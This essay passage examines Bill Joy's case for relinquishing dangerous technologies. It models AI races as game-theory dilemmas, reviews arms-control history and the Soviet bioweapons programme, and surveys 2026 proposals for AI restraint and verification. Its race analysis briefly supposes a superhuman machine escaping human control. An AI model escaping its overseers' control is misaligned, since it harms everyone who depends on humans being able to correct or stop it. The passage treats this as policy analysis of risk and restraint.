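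Joy chose relinquishment after ruling out two alternatives. One was to leave Earth before disaster struck, but he asked who would take responsibility for everyone left behind, and suspected the dangers would follow the travellers. The other was to build shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy answered that the shield might attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought shields against germs and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats.

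Joy was probably right about Drexler's shield, since a system able to destroy replicators anywhere on Earth would also be a formidable weapon. He was less convincing about germs, because vaccines and better ventilation protect people without endangering the biosphere. He also judged the alternatives more harshly than his own proposal, relinquishment. Even if every shield would fail, relinquishment might fail too, and Vinge had given a reason to expect that it would.

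### Vinge's argument as a game

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to build a superhuman machine. If both stop, nothing changes and each scores 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both build, neither gets ahead and each loses 2 by racing. The table gives A's score first.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | –10, 10 |
| **A builds** | 10, –10 | –2, –2 |

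A does better by building whether or not B builds, since 10 is better than 0 and –2 is better than –10. The same is true of B, so both build and get –2 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it captures Vinge's claim well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to represent the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, then argues against that case. The numbers here are invented, but Vinge's conclusion depends only on their order.

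Verification can change the result. If the countries agree to stop, and inspectors catch a country cheating early enough for the other side to start building too, that country scores –2 instead of 10. Cheating is then worse on average than complying if inspectors catch more than five cheats in six. An additional penalty of 8 for being caught lowers that threshold to one in two.

Penalties have a limit, though. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh a state's survival. Trade sanctions won't deter a government that thinks it will perish if it loses the race.

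The game changes more if the countries believe that winning could also be fatal. Suppose a superhuman machine might escape control, and that an escape would lower each country's score by 100, whichever country built the machine. The next table shows one country's average score for stopping and for building.

| Chance of disaster | If the rival stops | If the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
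| None | Stop 0, build 10 | Stop –10, build –2 | Build |
| 10% if anyone builds | Stop 0, build –1 | Stop –19, build –11.8 | Copy the rival |
| 10% if one builds, 20% if both do | Stop 0, build –1 | Stop –19, build –21.6 | Stop |

In the middle row, each country wants to build only if it expects the other to build. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma and considers it a better model of a race to superintelligence than the prisoner's dilemma. The countries could then settle into either restraint or a race, and either one is stable once both countries expect it. Vinge could therefore be right that frightened governments would carry on, but they would do so out of mistrust rather than for the advantage of winning.

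The last row adds the assumption that a race makes disaster more likely, because hurried developers cut corners on safety. *Against racing to AGI* relies on this assumption and also argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If the extra danger is large enough, a country should stay out of the race even when its rival builds. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

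However, both countries have to believe in the danger. If B puts the chance of disaster at 1%, it expects to gain 8.9 by building alone, so it builds. In the middle row, A would then build too, despite its fears. With twenty countries, the most optimistic one could start the race.

Vinge could also reply that developers take many small steps, each of which looks worthwhile, rather than making one big decision to build. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game like this. In a single round, two players who develop unsafely score 2 each, while two who develop safely score 1 each. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each. Two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that becomes more likely as the risks add up. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13%, both would have done better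 to develop safely, although the unsafe choice still looked better in every round. A government that waits for an obviously bad step may therefore wait too long.

### The weapons countries gave up

Joy wanted to show that countries had escaped this kind of trap before, but his earliest example was a plan that failed. In 1946 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. Joy considered this a form of relinquishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, so it needed the United States and the Soviet Union to work together.

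The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, with sanctions for countries that broke the rules. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the sanctions doomed the plan, though Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. According to the blog post *you need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the Soviets objected partly because they would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for an American promise to give up nuclear weapons eventually. Negotiations dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

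In the game, penalties help to keep an agreement stable, but in 1946 they made it harder to reach one. The table also has the two countries starting in equal positions, which they didn't in 1946. If the deal had collapsed halfway, the Soviets would have revealed their laboratories and the Americans would still have had the bomb. A treaty on AI could face the same problem if one country is ahead when the talks begin.

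Joy's "shining example" was the unilateral American decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons. He explained that these weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so making them would mainly help terrorists and hostile states. Events supported the point about copying. CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that the Soviets adapted a biological bomblet almost directly from American designs, some of which the Pentagon had published.

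But the United States already had nuclear weapons, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. In the table, its payoff for building alone would be negative, so it faced no dilemma. Few companies or governments think of AI this way. The comparison would work better if they believed rivals would quickly steal or copy whatever they built.

Joy also cited two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop or produce such weapons. Britain's draft had included verification and a ban on research, but CISSM records that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, including at commercial chemical plants. It was slow to work. Russia had destroyed none of its stockpile by April 2001, and the last of the stockpiles that members had declared was destroyed by the United States in 2023. Although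 Syria used chemical weapons after joining, the treaty is still better evidence for Joy than the biological one, because it led countries to destroy weapons they had kept.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Ken Alibek was deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of the programme, before he defected in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, which he calls the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world.

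About 15% of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was real civilian research, which helped hide the weapons programme. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 were cleared to know officially that the work was for offensive weapons. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 64 people, Soviet officials covered up the cause. CISSM counts eighteen years in which the Soviet Union cheated successfully. Western governments got their first major inside account when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of another institute, defected in October 1989.

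The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence that a ban without inspections can fail. Joy's essay doesn't mention the programme, although Russia had admitted in 1992 that it violated the biological weapons treaty. Joy wrote that relinquishment would need a verification system "similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". The treaty had no such system. Negotiators were trying to add one when he wrote, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

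The programme supports Vinge less clearly than it seems to. He expected countries to break bans for the advantages, and some Soviet officials saw a chance to get ahead once the Americans had stopped. But the Soviets never completed a long-range missile to deliver the weapons, and their stockpile contained only older agents that had not been genetically modified. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history, says the book leaves unresolved why the Soviets wanted the weapons and whom they meant to attack.

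The Soviet motive was partly domestic. CISSM describes a 1971 memorandum in which Soviet scientists promoted biological weapons largely because they were competing for molecular genetics funding. The United States had also been feeding the Soviets false information about a secret American programme, though no available Politburo document shows that this affected the decision. A country may therefore break a ban even when the benefit is doubtful, because an ambitious institute or ministry wants the work. The United States did not restart its own weapons programme when it learned of the Soviet one, so one country's cheating doesn't always start an arms race.

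### Checking on companies

Joy thought relinquishment would be harder to verify for his three technologies than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear work divided fairly well into military and civilian parts, bomb tests were hard to hide, and instruments could detect radioactivity. With commercial technologies, an inspector would have to tell forbidden projects from legitimate ones that use the same equipment, and would need more access the harder they were to tell apart.

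Companies would resist inspection because it could expose trade secrets. Joy suggested new protection for intellectual property in return for openness. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. The Soviet case suggests that informants can matter a great deal, since Pasechnik and Alibek revealed what outsiders had failed to prove. But Pasechnik came forward seventeen years after his country signed the treaty, and a similar delay would be far too long to stop a machine that takes two years to build.

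AI development in 2026 is easier to check in one way, because training the most powerful models takes large data centres that use a lot of electricity. A government could find most of these buildings and count their chips. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, since a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside like one answering customers' questions. An inspector who examined the software could tell the difference, but would also see some of the company's most valuable secrets.

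### The replies to Joy

On 1 April 2000, several of Joy's critics debated him at a Stanford symposium organised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Moravec told the audience that the possibility of stopping the technologies was "essentially zero", according to the transcript in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He argued that small groups could develop them, which was Joy's own reason for fearing them, and that competition would keep companies working on them.

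The most serious problem with Joy's proposal is that the easier something dangerous is to build, the more a ban matters and the less likely it is to succeed. Joy could reply that even a partial ban would leave fewer people with the knowledge to build such things, but one release of a contagious disease could be enough to cause a disaster.

In notes reproduced in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle argues that "bad guys" would get the technology anyway, that people who don't do the research won't understand the danger, and that technology saves lives. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and an attendee thought Merkle avoided the question. The question mattered because having the technology first protects a country only if the technology helps defenders more than attackers.

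The computer scientist John Holland, who was more moderate, thought that regulation and open discussion could work and that the priority was to avoid very large, irreversible mistakes. This advice is sensible, but it requires people to recognise such mistakes before making them, which Joy doubted they could do.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but disagreed about how much technology to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that banning whole fields would drive them underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out only particular designs. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. In a design by Merkle, replicators would have to get all their instructions from a secure central computer.

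These limits would prevent many accidents and have few drawbacks. They would not stop someone who wanted to cause harm, so Kurzweil also called for regulation, surveillance and defences. His argument about research going underground applies well to genetics, which needs only a modest laboratory, but less well to the largest AI models, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

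Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology without the bad, and agreed that the two are deeply entangled. But if they were completely entangled, Kurzweil's own fine-grained limits would be impossible too. He and Joy seem to have disagreed mostly about where limits could practically be set.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. He thought they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. However, a computer's owner can restore it from a backup, which nobody can do for a person. Kurzweil expected a much stronger response to anything deadly, and Moravec thought that a thousand times as many people would work against an engineered disease as had created it. COVID-19 later gave both sides some support. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a fully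 tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but nearly two million people had died by the end of the year, according to official counts.

The philosopher Max More went further than Kurzweil, calling relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to it, and that if only responsible people gave up the technologies, they would be disarming themselves. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves. More also described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that happens one person at a time, and thought it wrong to delay research that might end it.

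About 60 million people die each year. If a technology would eventually prevent half of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths. In a world of about eight billion people, the delay would still save more lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower this threshold. More's argument therefore counts against long delays that do little for safety, but not against a short one that makes disaster noticeably less likely.

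More also said he would reject relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances, because he valued the search for knowledge and overcoming human limits above mere survival. People may make this choice for themselves, but it is much harder to justify making it for everyone else.

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, objected that Joy saw technology advancing rapidly but overlooked the society around it. John Seely Brown ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They noted that protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened local residents had drastically slowed nuclear power, and that consumer boycotts and protests were also slowing genetically modified crops. They added that warnings can prevent what they predict, as they believed Thomas Malthus's warning of mass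 starvation had done.

This is a better reply to Vinge than to Joy. Nuclear power offered clear economic advantages, yet several countries held back from it without an international ban. But France came to get about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants, and farmers in the Americas kept planting genetically modified crops. Social pressure can slow a technology in one place while it spreads elsewhere. That may be enough when the dangers are mostly local, but a superhuman machine built in one country could endanger every country.

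Brown and Duguid were also confident that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computers were about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. Language models have since made the second claim look badly wrong. Brown and Duguid's point about society doesn't depend on that claim, although a society that thinks it has decades to respond may respond too late.

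Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to relinquish. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as saying that people can't even agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. But if people foresee effects that poorly, they can't be confident that going ahead is safe either, and they couldn't correct a mistake that killed everyone as they can correct one about cars.

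Some of the disagreement was smaller than it sounded. At Stanford, Kurzweil read a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on computers, but later that day Kurzweil conceded that going full speed with everything was probably naive. Joy also softened his position a little. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, summarises the message of a later talk by Joy as "proceed with caution", since people can't pick the future but can steer it.

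### Attempts at restraint in 2026

Most of the recent proposals concern AI alone. According to Common Dreams, the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until the government had written safety rules, and create a new cabinet-level agency. Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, wanted companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiated an international deal with China.

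Opponents of a halt argue, much as Vinge did, that China would then build such machines first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, replied that extinction would affect everyone and that China was worried about it too. If he is right, the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, and talks could help by showing each what the other believes. If either government thinks the danger is slight, talks alone won't be enough.

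In the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence, and a later article argued against one. The later article accepts that AI needs government standards, testing and approval, but considers AI more likely to save humanity than destroy it. An AI that could design a new virus could also design a vaccine, so banning such systems might leave people less safe. This is a fair objection to a ban on all advanced AI, but a treaty could permit systems that design vaccines and still forbid ones that outperform people at nearly everything.

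The article also describes intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty. This is an exaggeration, since people can measure whether a machine proves theorems or writes working software, but it does point to a difficulty in drafting a treaty, because inspectors need a definite limit to enforce. A treaty could limit the computing power used to train a model, but better methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to fall to about a thirtieth of its original level within five years.

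The American government has chosen voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Auditors could help solve the verification problem, because companies may be more willing to hold back if outsiders can confirm that their rivals are too. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company can meet these deadlines while developing more powerful models as fast as before.

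American companies may also face legal trouble if they agree to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements are weaker evidence of a deal than a signed agreement would be, but the suit shows why companies might be afraid to sign one.

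Antitrust law is meant to keep companies in something like a prisoner's dilemma. If every airline could trust the others not to cut fares, passengers would pay more. The same rules can be harmful when companies are competing to take risks with other people's lives. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey a law don't need a private deal.

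Britain wants to begin with international principles. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from his office, says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to start. Disclosure and independent checks would also give governments practice at verification before they need it for stricter rules. But a country could accept all these principles and still race to build a superhuman machine, as long as it said that people would remain in control.
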